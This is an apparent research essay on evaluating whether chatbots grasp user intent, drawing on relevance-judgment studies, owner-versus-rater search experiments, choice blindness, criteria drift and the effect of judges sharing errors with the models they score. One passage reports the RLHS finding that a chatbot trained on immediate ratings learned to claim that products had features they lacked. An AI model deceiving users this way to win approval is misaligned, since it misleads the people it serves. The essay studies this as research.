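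Being able to respond matters because speakers and listeners settle on a description together. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue that a speaker prefers to start with a simple phrase, which the listener can accept or the two can repair, expand or replace until both are satisfied. They try to keep their joint effort low, so they have little reason to go on once the listener has understood. An overhearer who is still lost can't ask for more. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list the difference between partners and overhearers as one of the theory's confirmed predictions.

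Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that asking a question takes both people, because the speaker hasn't succeeded in asking it until the listener has understood it. In one exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the end of the question to check it and answers only after he confirms.

Anyone who labels a finished chat is an overhearer. If the building manager and a chatbot have spent ten messages working out what "simple" means for her tenants, a rater can read all ten but can't check his interpretation with her. The rater's disadvantage may be smaller than the overhearers' in the experiments, because chatbots rarely check what people mean and so give requesters less feedback than a matcher would.

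When a conversation has only one message, neither the model nor the rater has had a chance to ask the requester what she meant. Both see only her opening phrase, which she may have kept simple because a human listener would ask if it wasn't enough. A benchmark of single messages is therefore especially likely to contain requests that outsiders can't interpret with confidence.

Requesters may also not notice that they have been unclear. Keysar and Henly found in 2002 that speakers tend to overestimate how well listeners understand them. The manager has her tenants in mind as she types, so she may not see the need for an explanation that a stranger would want.

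### What outsiders recover well and badly

Outside raters do best on what a request states or strongly implies. They can usually tell what it is about and whether the answer depends on the user's location, and they recognise emotions the writer puts into words. They can also predict fairly well which of two replies a user will prefer, especially when they can test the replies, as the programmers did by running the code.

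Sarcasm is harder. Raters caught 70% of the sarcastic tweets, but made almost as many false accusations of sarcasm as correct ones.

Outsiders did worst at judging why somebody was asking and what sort of answer would satisfy them. They did little better than chance at judging the purpose of a search or how specific its goal was. They were also poor at judging whether the searcher needed something current, cared about the authority of the source or wanted text rather than pictures. These results come from the short queries of 11 academics, so outsiders may do better on a typical chatbot prompt, which is longer, but "make this shorter" is as short as many searches. An outsider can reliably label it as a request to edit a notice, but would mostly be guessing about who the notice is for and how much detail the manager wants to keep.

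## Whether the choice of rater changes which system scores best

Outside raters who misread many requests might still pick the system that the requesters would have picked. Search researchers have tested this since the 1960s, mostly with relevance judgments, and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Rankings that survive disagreement

In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton compared different people's judgments of which documents were relevant to the same search requests. They found that search systems ranked in the same order regardless of whose judgments were used, even though the judges often disagreed. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, list the overlap between the judges as 0.30, meaning that two judges both accepted only 30% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

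*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports a larger test run at NIST, the US standards agency that organises TREC. The test used 48 search topics from 1995. The person who created each topic judged the documents first, and two other assessors then judged a sample of them. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part.

The overlaps between the topic's author and the other two assessors were 0.421 and 0.494. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, estimates that the overlaps for all the documents would have been 0.295 and 0.350. The sample contained 91% of the documents that the topic's author had called relevant but only 14% of the others, so it left out many that a second assessor might have accepted.

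With three sets of judgments per topic, one can put together 3^48 different answer keys by choosing one assessor for each topic. Voorhees ranked the systems with different combinations and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one reverses the other. NIST reported an average tau of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. For 33 systems, the number that searched the full collection, about 16 of the 528 pairs would swap.

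In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides on information retrieval, Voorhees argues that disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes how systems compare. She accepts that a system's score changes with the assessor and considers that score meaningless in isolation. On this view, researchers can reasonably report that one model understands more requests than another, but not that it understands 60% of them.

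Her result is less reassuring for chatbot requests, which lack the descriptions and narratives her assessors had. With these included, her topics averaged about 88 words, according to Parry and colleagues.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment without descriptions. They took 43 queries from a 2019 TREC collection drawn from Bing's logs and assigned each to two new annotators from a group of eight search researchers. The annotators also wrote down what they thought the searcher wanted, and their answers sometimes differed widely. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one pictured a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. Another rejected nearly every document because they pictured a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions.

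The rankings still had an average tau of 0.88 to 0.90, so about 94% to 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. This is good evidence that rankings can stay much the same when raters interpret a request differently. But the original labels presumably came from outsiders too, since the queries were from Bing's users. If so, the experiment shows that one group of outsiders can replace another, but not whether the searchers would have produced the same ranking.

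The systems that moved most in the rankings were built on large language models or trained to imitate them. When two systems often swapped places despite a large gap in their scores, one was usually built on a large language model and the other on a smaller neural network. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly, but RankZephyr, also built on a language model, often rose. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

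They also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems. The best combination of annotators reached 0.81 against the original labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the leading systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only be better at matching the original assessor's interpretation. The two best systems often differ in score by less than the annotators do, so rankings that are stable overall are little help in choosing between them.

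Bailey and colleagues found a clearer limit in 2008, when rankings changed slightly but consistently, which they attributed to wide differences in the judges' expertise. Voorhees's main experiment mostly avoided such differences by using only TREC's own assessors. But she found similar results with judges from outside the agency, so unfamiliar judges don't always change a ranking.

### Searchers judging their own queries

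Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, made one of two options worse on purpose and checked whether searchers and outside raters noticed. This tested both groups against a standard that neither had set, whereas most such comparisons treat the requester's answer as correct by definition.

The researchers invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States, seven times over 19 weeks, to look through their Google history and submit a query they had typed for their own reasons. This produced 23,530 queries. In six experiments, assessors saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side and either picked the list they would prefer if they were the person searching or said they had no preference. The researchers sent each query to its owner and five other assessors, placed the lists on random sides and didn't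 reveal whose query it was.

The first five experiments relied on the principle that Google's own order is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it. The table shows how one list was made worse and how many assessors would have been needed to establish that people preferred the other.

| Experiment | How the worse list differed | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results 42–50 instead of 12–20, below the same top result | 19 | 24 |
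| 2 | Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Result 21 inserted in fifth place in a list of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Results for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

Raters scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. Owners had a higher average than outsiders in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5. But outsiders also preferred the better list in every experiment, so the choice of rater never changed which list won. Using owners reduced the number of judgments needed to find the winner by 41% in experiment 2 and 44% in experiment 5, but made no difference in experiment 3.

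In experiment 1, outsiders picked the worse list about as often as owners did but more often had no preference. In experiment 5, they picked the worse list more often than owners did. That experiment compared lists for slightly different queries, such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" and the same words without "Mastercard", and an owner would know whether the missing word mattered.

Owners might also have preferred the better list because they remembered it. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was Google's actual top ten, which they had probably seen when they first searched. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to avoid this problem by using two lists that differed equally from the original, and owners still did significantly better. Memory doesn't explain why owners had no clear advantage in experiment 3, but it may have added to their advantage in experiments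 2 and 5, where the savings were largest.

The queries weren't a random sample of what people type, either. They contained about half as many spelling errors as queries from Google's logs, perhaps because assessors who had corrected a typo submitted the corrected version. If owners tended to submit their clearer queries, outsiders would have more trouble with ordinary ones. The analysis also covered only the 39% to 55% of queries in each experiment for which both the owner and at least one outsider had responded.

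Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew in advance which list was better. Outsiders judged the change negatively, as human assessors had in earlier tests. Owners were close to neutral, and so were measurements of user behavior in live traffic. The difference between owners and outsiders was statistically significant. By relying on outsiders, Google could have rejected a change that its users hardly minded.

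Experiment 6 is the most direct evidence from search that outside raters can mislead a company about a product, but nobody outside Google can check it. Chouldechova and Mease withheld the details of the change and the traffic data, and they admit that they can't make a convincing argument without them. They also chose this case because it had puzzled Google's engineers. Different evaluation methods had usually agreed with one another, so the experiment shows that raters can mislead a company, but not how often they do.

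### Random and systematic misreading

Whether outsiders' mistakes change the winner depends less on how many they make than on whether the mistakes fall equally on both systems.

Suppose requesters would accept 60% of the replies from system X and 70% of those from system Y. Outside raters get each verdict wrong with probability e, whichever system wrote the reply. If requesters would accept a share p of a system's replies, raters will accept

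p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

The first term on the left counts the good replies that raters correctly accept, and the second counts the bad ones they accept by mistake. Since e is the same for both systems, subtracting one score from the other leaves the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). With e = 0.2, X scores 56% and Y scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but Y still wins. Random mistakes can't reverse the order unless raters are wrong more than half the time.

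These raters do make the winner harder to detect. For the gap to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about 540 replies from each system with these raters, compared with 180 with perfect labels.

This fits the first five experiments at Google. If outsiders were just like owners except that they sometimes reversed a preference at random, reversing about one preference in nine would explain the extra assessors in experiments 2 and 5. Experiment 1 would require fewer reversals and experiment 3 would require none, so no single error rate for outsiders applies to every comparison.

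The order also holds if raters are too strict or too lenient, provided they treat both systems alike. If they wrongly reject a share f of good replies and wrongly accept a share g of bad ones, the gap between the systems' scores shrinks by the factor (1 − f − g). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* offers a possible example. Human assessors were stricter than the model judge UMBRELA, yet the two sets of labels ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams very similarly. Both sets rated relevance, and the human labels came from assessors rather than searchers, so the result doesn't show that either set matches what searchers wanted.

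Systematic misreading by raters is more dangerous. Suppose system X interprets "make this shorter" literally and trims the text, while system Y uses the rest of the conversation to infer what the person wants. Requesters again accept 60% of X's replies and 70% of Y's. Raters agree with requesters about all of X's replies, but they reject a fifth of Y's correct inferences because they don't see why anyone would want a simpler notice. Y's score falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, below X's 60%.

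If each system wrote 100 replies, these raters would get only 14 of the 200 verdicts wrong, or 7%. The raters who made random mistakes were wrong 20% of the time and still picked the right winner. In this example, Y loses if raters reject more than one in seven of its correct inferences.

Only the systematic case can explain experiment 6, where outsiders were more negative about the change than owners were. Random mistakes pull scores towards zero, so they would have made outsiders look more neutral than owners. Outsiders must have shared some reason for disliking the change that most owners didn't have, but the published account doesn't include it.

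*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* provides further evidence that assessors' disagreements aren't purely random. Two assessors' likelihood of disagreeing about a document depended strongly on how highly the search systems had ranked it. The paper then simulated new assessors by changing verdicts, either at a fixed rate or at a rate that depended on the document's rank. The second method produced scores much closer to those from real assessors, but it left the ranking of systems less stable. The paper suggests that the method itself may be partly responsible for this instability, because a document's rank depends on the systems being compared.

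It also cites a case similar to that of systems X and Y, from TREC's evaluation of searches for legal evidence. People did a lot of manual work to decide what to retrieve, so their results reflected their own reading of the request. When the organisers corrected the assessors' errors, the relative scores changed a lot. A system that acts on its own interpretation of a request is at more risk than a keyword-matching system of being marked down by raters who interpret the request differently.

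This partly reconciles the studies. In 1995, TREC compared systems that all ranked documents from a detailed topic, so an assessor's unusual opinion would tend to affect many of them in the same way. Chatbots can differ in how far they go beyond the literal request, and raters are likely to misjudge how far the requester wanted them to go. A researcher comparing two chatbots can check for this by asking some requesters about replies from each, then comparing the kinds and rates of outside raters' mistakes for each chatbot, since a single error rate for the whole benchmark would hide any difference.

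### Which chatbot wins for which user

Chatbot users often test models themselves because they don't trust benchmarks to predict which one will suit them. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) study this "vibe-testing", in which people try their own prompts on a model and judge the replies by their own standards. Of the 51 people they surveyed, mostly technical users, 82% had done it, and 86% said that a model had at least once felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

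In April 2026, they published an experiment that automates the practice for programming. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise, efficient code. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might have phrased them, keeping the task the same. Other models judged pairs of replies from that user's point of view. If only one reply passed the problem's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise, the judges compared qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work, weighted according to the user's description.

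The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on 100 short Python problems. The neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

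The first column isolates the effect of the rater, because the prompts were the same for everyone. GPT-5.1 almost always lost when the judge rated from the beginner's point of view and almost always won when the judge rated from the advanced developer's. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length like a tutor. A benchmark that weighted the two users equally would put GPT-5.1 at 47%, which looks like a close contest even though each user had a clear favourite.

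The last column changes both the request and the judging. When the prompt reflected what the beginner wanted, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the comparisons. On the original prompts, the judge had information about the beginner that the models didn't. GPT-5.1 apparently lost there because the prompt left a preference unstated, and could satisfy that preference when the prompt made it clearer. Which model is better for beginners therefore depends on how much they say about themselves.

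Not every comparison flipped. GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o for the researcher and the advanced developer with either kind of prompt, and personalisation had less effect on the comparison between two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The neutral rewrites mostly left the results unchanged, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain the flips.

However, language models played imaginary users, so no real user judged whether a model had met their own need. Six graduate students, also taking the imaginary users' point of view, checked 32 of the comparisons and agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. That is encouraging, but Itzhak and colleagues had chosen comparisons that were easier to assess and on which at least two model judges agreed. Across the whole experiment, the model judges agreed with one another 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39.

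The experiment also measured preference rather than intent. All four users wanted a program that solved the same problem, but they liked different sorts of answers. The experiment shows that changing the judge's assumptions about the user can reverse a comparison between chatbots, but the researchers supplied those assumptions. A real beginner might care less about friendly explanations than the imaginary one did, in which case the 3% would be the misleading figure.

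## How far requesters' own accounts shift

A requester can give different accounts of what they wanted at different times. A building manager, for example, wanted a notice her tenants could follow, but after reading the reply she said she had wanted just the dates and instructions. A researcher who asked her both before and after she read the reply would have two labels for one request and have to choose between them.

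Her answers could differ because she has forgotten what she wanted. She could also be rationalising, which means working out a plausible reason for what she typed and mistaking it for a memory. She may have learned what she wants from the reply, or she may have had no definite intent when she typed and settled on one only later.

Forgetting and rationalising lead requesters to misreport what they meant when they asked. A requester who learns from the reply has really changed her mind, so "I want just the dates" can be true of what she wants now. She is wrong only if she adds that she wanted this all along. If she had no definite intent when she asked, any label that names one is wrong, even if she supplied it herself.

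### Before the reply

Suppose the researcher asks the manager what she meant as soon as she sends the request. She has had almost no time to forget and has no reply to learn from, but she can still be wrong about her own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgments. When asked why they did something, people may rely on general ideas about what causes such behaviour rather than on a memory of their own thinking, and be right only when those ideas happen to fit. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they cited differences they thought they saw between the pairs.

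Other psychologists disputed this. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data don't hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. It also objects that they treated similar answers from participants and observers as evidence that participants have no special access to their own minds. That objection seems fair, since the two groups could also give the same reason because it is correct.

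This dispute is about causes, which matters for labelling intent. Nisbett and Wilson quote an earlier psychologist's remark that "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking" appears in consciousness. The people in the stocking experiment knew which pair they preferred but were wrong about why. Similarly, the manager can know that she wants a simpler notice without knowing what gave her the idea.

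Asking her to choose between "shorter" and "simpler" is therefore safer than asking for her reasons, which participants in *ThoughtTrace* had to give. But some reasons are goals, and people probably know their goals better than the causes of their behaviour. She is reliable when she says that the notice is for people learning English, but less so if she tries to explain why she typed "shorter" when she meant "simpler".

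She may also have had no definite intent beyond a feeling that the notice was too long to pin up. If a form then offers her "fewer words" and "simpler words" as options, the researcher will record an intent that the form helped create.

Jin and colleagues expect something like this in their own data. They warn that asking people about their thoughts can change both the thoughts and what people write, an effect called *reactivity*. People who know they will have to explain a message may adopt a clearer intention or a stronger preference, because definite states of mind are easier to describe than ambiguous ones. Jin and colleagues therefore call their notes "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred".

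Reactivity can spoil a benchmark even when every label is accurate. If the manager knows that she must give her reasons, she may think of her tenants before she types and write "make this simpler for people learning English". Her note will match that request, but without the study she would have sent a vaguer request. A model tested on many such requests would look better at inferring intent than it is in ordinary use.

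Jin and colleagues consider reactivity unavoidable, because people who report their thoughts know someone is observing them. That is true of any one participant, but a researcher can still measure the average effect on requests. She could give the buttons for adding notes to a random half of the participants and compare how much detail the two groups put into their messages. She could also ask people about a message without warning them first, although this works only once per person.

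### Just after the reply

Once the manager has read the 120 dense words, she can learn from them. The clearest evidence of such learning comes from people who grade model outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study of nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models. They had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets, and they graded some of its outputs as they worked.

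Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. The paper calls these changes *criteria drift*. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

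Some of these changes seem to have occurred because the participant had no definite intent to begin with. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags. One participant wanted it to ignore "#Nike", another was happy with "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone, and a third began to wonder which was acceptable only after seeing both kinds of output. Before then, the third participant could have told a researcher that hashtags were unwelcome, but not what to do about "Nike", having never considered it.

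The change from "every name" to "most names" is harder to classify. The two participants may have learned that their rule was too strict for their purpose, which would be a real change of mind. Or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. In the second case, an answer key made after the reply would be too generous, since people would report having wanted roughly what they got.

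In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The paper raises the same question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a response to those particular outputs. Showing people different replies to the same request could help answer it. If they all ended up with similar criteria, the replies probably helped them discover what they wanted, but if each person's criteria resembled the reply they had seen, the replies probably shaped what they said.

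Criteria can also look more stable than they are. One of the nine practitioners twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad. Nine people are too few to show how common any of this is, and most of them worked with a prompt the researchers had written. They were also setting rules for a whole batch of outputs, so the study measured changes in their standards, not in what someone meant by one request.

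In a larger study, *User Evaluation of Query Quality* (Wu, Kelly and Huang, 2012), 40 people rated other people's search queries from one to five stars. For each of eight queries, they read a description of what the searcher needed, rated the query, looked through ten search results and rated the query again. After an interview, they repeated the procedure for two of the queries without access to their earlier ratings.

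| Average rating | First time | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding query, before results | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Fact-finding query, after results | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Exploratory query, before results | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Exploratory query, after results | 2.80 | 3.23 |

The ratings people gave before seeing results rose slightly on the repeat, but not significantly, and Wu, Kelly and Huang call them fairly stable. The ratings given after seeing results rose significantly for both kinds of query. Within the main session, though, ratings mostly changed little after people saw the results, and they usually fell when someone found nothing relevant to an exploratory query.

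The most likely explanation for the rise is that people looked at different evidence the second time, since they opened fewer results and not the same ones. Wu, Kelly and Huang also mention fatigue. Comparing averages can also hide changes, because individual ratings can move in opposite directions and cancel out. And since people were judging the quality of strangers' queries, the result is only indirectly relevant to intent. Still, it suggests that the manager's answer to "did you get what you wanted?" will depend on which parts of the reply she read, a source of variation that "what do you want?" doesn't have.

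### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can also rationalise more easily once they have seen a reply, because they can draw reasons from it. Experiments on *choice blindness* show how far such rationalising can go. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

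People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who mentioned the swap later raised the figure to at most 26%. People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Sometimes they cited a feature found only in the photograph they were holding, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. At other times they described the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

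*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

Wenbin Wu adapted the experiment to chatbot replies. Fifty people each read a series of prompts with two replies and selected the better one. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen a reply linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as their choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

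Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the photograph experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite or embarrassed to say so. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* says that many people miss such swaps even when researchers take attention, engagement and social effects into account. But participants' silence may explain part of Wenbin Wu's result. In his study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who hadn't reported any could describe them afterwards.

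He argues that whether the person privately noticed the swap makes no difference to companies that train models on such choices, because a wrong label does the same damage either way. It does matter for research on intent, because someone who noticed the swap and said nothing still remembers what they chose, and a better question could recover it. Some of the justifications in his study also matched the original choice even though the person hadn't reported a swap. In these cases, the original preference had apparently survived and the person's report was misleading.

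These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for requesters. People have little at stake when they choose between two strangers' faces or two replies to somebody else's prompt, whereas the manager has to live with her tenants' reaction to the notice. According to Wenbin Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in experiments on moral attitudes, which suggests that they are harder to fool about things they care about but still miss many swaps.

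Nobody secretly swaps replies in an ordinary chat, either, but a chatbot can do something similar by accident. If it opens with "Here is the more concise version you wanted" when the manager hadn't wanted concision, she might still explain why she did. The experiments don't test this, but a researcher can avoid the risk by asking her what she meant before she sees how the model interpreted her request.

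### After using the reply

Suppose the manager pins up the dense 120-word notice and several tenants fail to let the engineer in. Their confusion may remind her that she wanted something they could follow, which would bring her account closer to her original intent. Her account may also move further away, because she has had longer to forget and may rationalise the failure by deciding that she had asked for a checklist.

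In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's satisfaction changes once they know the outcome. They gave 200 people imaginary shopping tasks with a specific requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

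Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots from the same model, one on judgments that simulated users made at the end of each conversation and the other on judgments that simulated users made after learning the outcome.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

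People at first liked the two chatbots about equally. But training on immediate judgments had encouraged one of them to claim that products had features they lacked, and satisfaction dropped by more than a point when buyers found out. That chatbot's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people's decisions had served them.

The participants' ratings dropped after they learned that the chatbot had misled them. Their intent can't explain the drop, because the researchers had given them the requirement in writing and it stayed the same throughout. They needn't have forgotten anything, either. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the two ratings that they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

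The experiment gives good reason to ask late when the question is whether the assistant helped, but not when the question is what the requester meant. The design also explains part of the drop, since buyers heard about the product immediately before the second rating and had little else to base it on. In real life, a person may never find out that a product lacks a feature, or may blame the shop.

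At this stage a researcher could ask the manager two questions, "What did you want when you sent this?" and "What would you ask for now?" If her answers differ, she knows she has changed her mind. If they are the same, she either hasn't changed her mind or hasn't noticed that she has.

### A week later

A 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows how easily people fail to notice that their own views have changed. Participants wrote an essay arguing against their own view. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it tended to move towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked these participants what view they had stated a week earlier, they said it was the same as their current one. People in a control group, whose views hadn't shifted, remembered their earlier views accurately.

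People could evidently remember an opinion for a week, but those who had changed their minds mistook their new opinion for their old one. If the same thing happens with requests, the manager will say next week that she always wanted just the dates and the instructions, and she will give the same answer to both of the researcher's questions. Her change of mind would be real, but her account of her original intent would be wrong, and only a record from the time of the request could reveal the error. People may remember a practical goal better than an opinion on a public issue, especially if they had to act on the goal.

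Forgetting can matter even over shorter periods. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) checked whether TREC's assessors, who usually make up the topics they judge, agreed with themselves. TREC's document collections contain many duplicates, such as mirrored web pages and repeated news reports, so an assessor had sometimes judged both copies for the same topic, though nobody had planned this as a test.

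Depending on the collection, the assessor called one copy relevant and the other irrelevant in 15% to 19% of duplicate pairs. When assessors could also choose "partially relevant", the figure reached 24%. These percentages leave out pairs in which the assessor rejected both copies, so the rate across all duplicates would be lower. When the researchers checked samples by hand, only about 3% of pairs weren't true duplicates.

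Assessors tended to have judged more documents between the two copies when their judgments were inconsistent. In one web collection, the average was 457 documents for inconsistent pairs and 207 for consistent ones. The gap was larger for inconsistent pairs in all five sets of judgments that Scholer and colleagues examined, though in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, which presumably reminded them of how they had judged the earlier copy.

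Scholer and colleagues suggest that assessors either forgot their criteria or changed them while judging. The judgments don't show which happened, although forgetting would be an error and a considered change of criteria might not be. When assessors reversed their verdict on a duplicate, the new verdict tended to match the one they had given to the document just before it, so their inconsistency was not purely random.

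Scholer and colleagues studied judgments of relevance, not intent, and measured the distance between judgments in documents rather than days. Even so, if people's standards shift during one judging task, a researcher should be wary of someone's memory of a three-word message from last week. The same doubt applies to the searchers whose labels showed how badly outside raters judged the purpose of a search. They labelled queries up to two days old, usually after seeing the results, so some of the raters' apparent errors may have been shifts in the searchers' own accounts.

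The finding about reminders suggests a way to partly reduce these shifts. In a separate set of TREC judgments, assessors searched for relevant documents themselves instead of working through a fixed list, and probably saw similar documents closer together. They judged 8% of duplicate pairs inconsistently, compared with 16% for the usual method on the same topics. A researcher interviewing the manager a week later could likewise show her the original notice and her request, but should leave out the reply, because it might remind her of what she learned from it rather than what she wanted beforehand.

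### The ceiling on scores

If requesters' reports are sometimes wrong, a model that knew exactly what every requester had meant would still score below 100%. A researcher can estimate how far below by asking each requester twice. Suppose that a request has two possible readings, that each report is right with probability r, and that an error in one report doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The reports agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

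a = r² + (1 − r)²

If 82% of requesters give the same answer twice, the chance that a single report is correct, r, is 0.9, because both reports would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. (An r of 0.1 also fits, but it would mean that people are wrong about what they meant 90% of the time.) An answer key that uses one report per requester would be wrong for one requester in ten, so a model that always identified what requesters meant would score 90%.

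Errors in the requesters' reports can also lower a model's score. If the model and the reports are each correct for 90% of requests, and their errors are unrelated, the model would match the key on 82% of requests. It would seem to misread almost one request in five, although it misread only one in ten.

But the same 82% agreement can arise in other ways, and a perfect model would score differently in each, even though the researcher always uses the first report as the answer key.

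| How requesters came to agree with themselves 82% of the time | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Both reports are right 90% of the time and err independently | 90% |
| The first report is always right and the second is right 82% of the time | 100% |
| 36% had no definite intent and answer at random each time, while the rest are always right | 82% |
| 10% make the same mistake twice, while the rest err independently | about 80% |

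The second row could describe people who remember their intent perfectly at first but, when asked again, confuse it with a later change of mind. In the third row, the answers to 36% of the requests are arbitrary, which leaves a model nothing to infer. Even a perfect model can only guess at those answers, and it loses 18 points as a result.

The last row is the most misleading, because people who are consistently wrong make the labels look good. In this example, ten of 100 requesters wanted a simpler text but, after reading a shorter one, came to believe they had wanted fewer words, and they say so both times. For 82% of all requesters to give the same answer twice, 72 of the other 90 must do so. Each report is then right for about 80 of those 90 and wrong for the first ten, so it is right for about 80 of the full 100. The researcher, who sees only the 82%, still calculates a ceiling of 90%.

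Suppose a second model knows what the other 90 people meant but makes the same mistake as the ten. It also matches the key on those ten, so it scores about 90% and appears to have reached the ceiling. The model that understood all 100 requesters scores about 80% and appears to have room for improvement.

Collecting one report before the reply and the other after it keeps a mistake caused by the reply from affecting both. The two reports are then probably not equally reliable, so their agreement rate gives a range instead of a single ceiling. If the reports agree 82% of the time, their errors are independent, and the earlier report is at least as reliable as the later one, then the earlier report is right for 90% to 100% of requesters.

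## Whether model judges share the errors of the models they score

If a judge and a model misread a request in the same way (a *shared error*), the judge marks the model right, which inflates the model's score. A judge that makes just as many mistakes, but on other requests, will usually make a reasonably good model look worse than it is.

Suppose 100 people each send a request with two possible readings. The model picks the reading the requester meant in 70 cases, and the judge does in 80. The judge's readings serve as the answer key, so the model's measured score is the number of requests on which the two agree.

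Suppose each of 100 requests has two possible readings, and the model picks the one the user meant on 70 of them and the judge on 80. The model's score is the percentage of requests on which it agrees with the judge. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 requests (80% of 70) and both are wrong on 6 (20% of 30), so the model scores 62%. But if all 20 of the judge's errors fall on requests that the model also got wrong, they agree on those 20 and on the 70 that the model got right, so the model scores 90%.

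| Errors that judge and model share | Both right | Both wrong | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 56 | 6 | 62% |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 90% |

The model and the judge are equally accurate in every row. In the third row, the score is correct only because ten errors in the model's favour happen to cancel ten against it.

Shared errors can also rank a worse model above a better one. A model that understood 85 of the 100 requesters, and whose errors were independent of the judge's, would score 71%, far below the score of the model in the last row.

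The measured score can't be off by more than the judge's error rate, which is 20 points here. When a request has three or more readings, the judge and the model can both misread it and still disagree, so only identical misreadings inflate the score.

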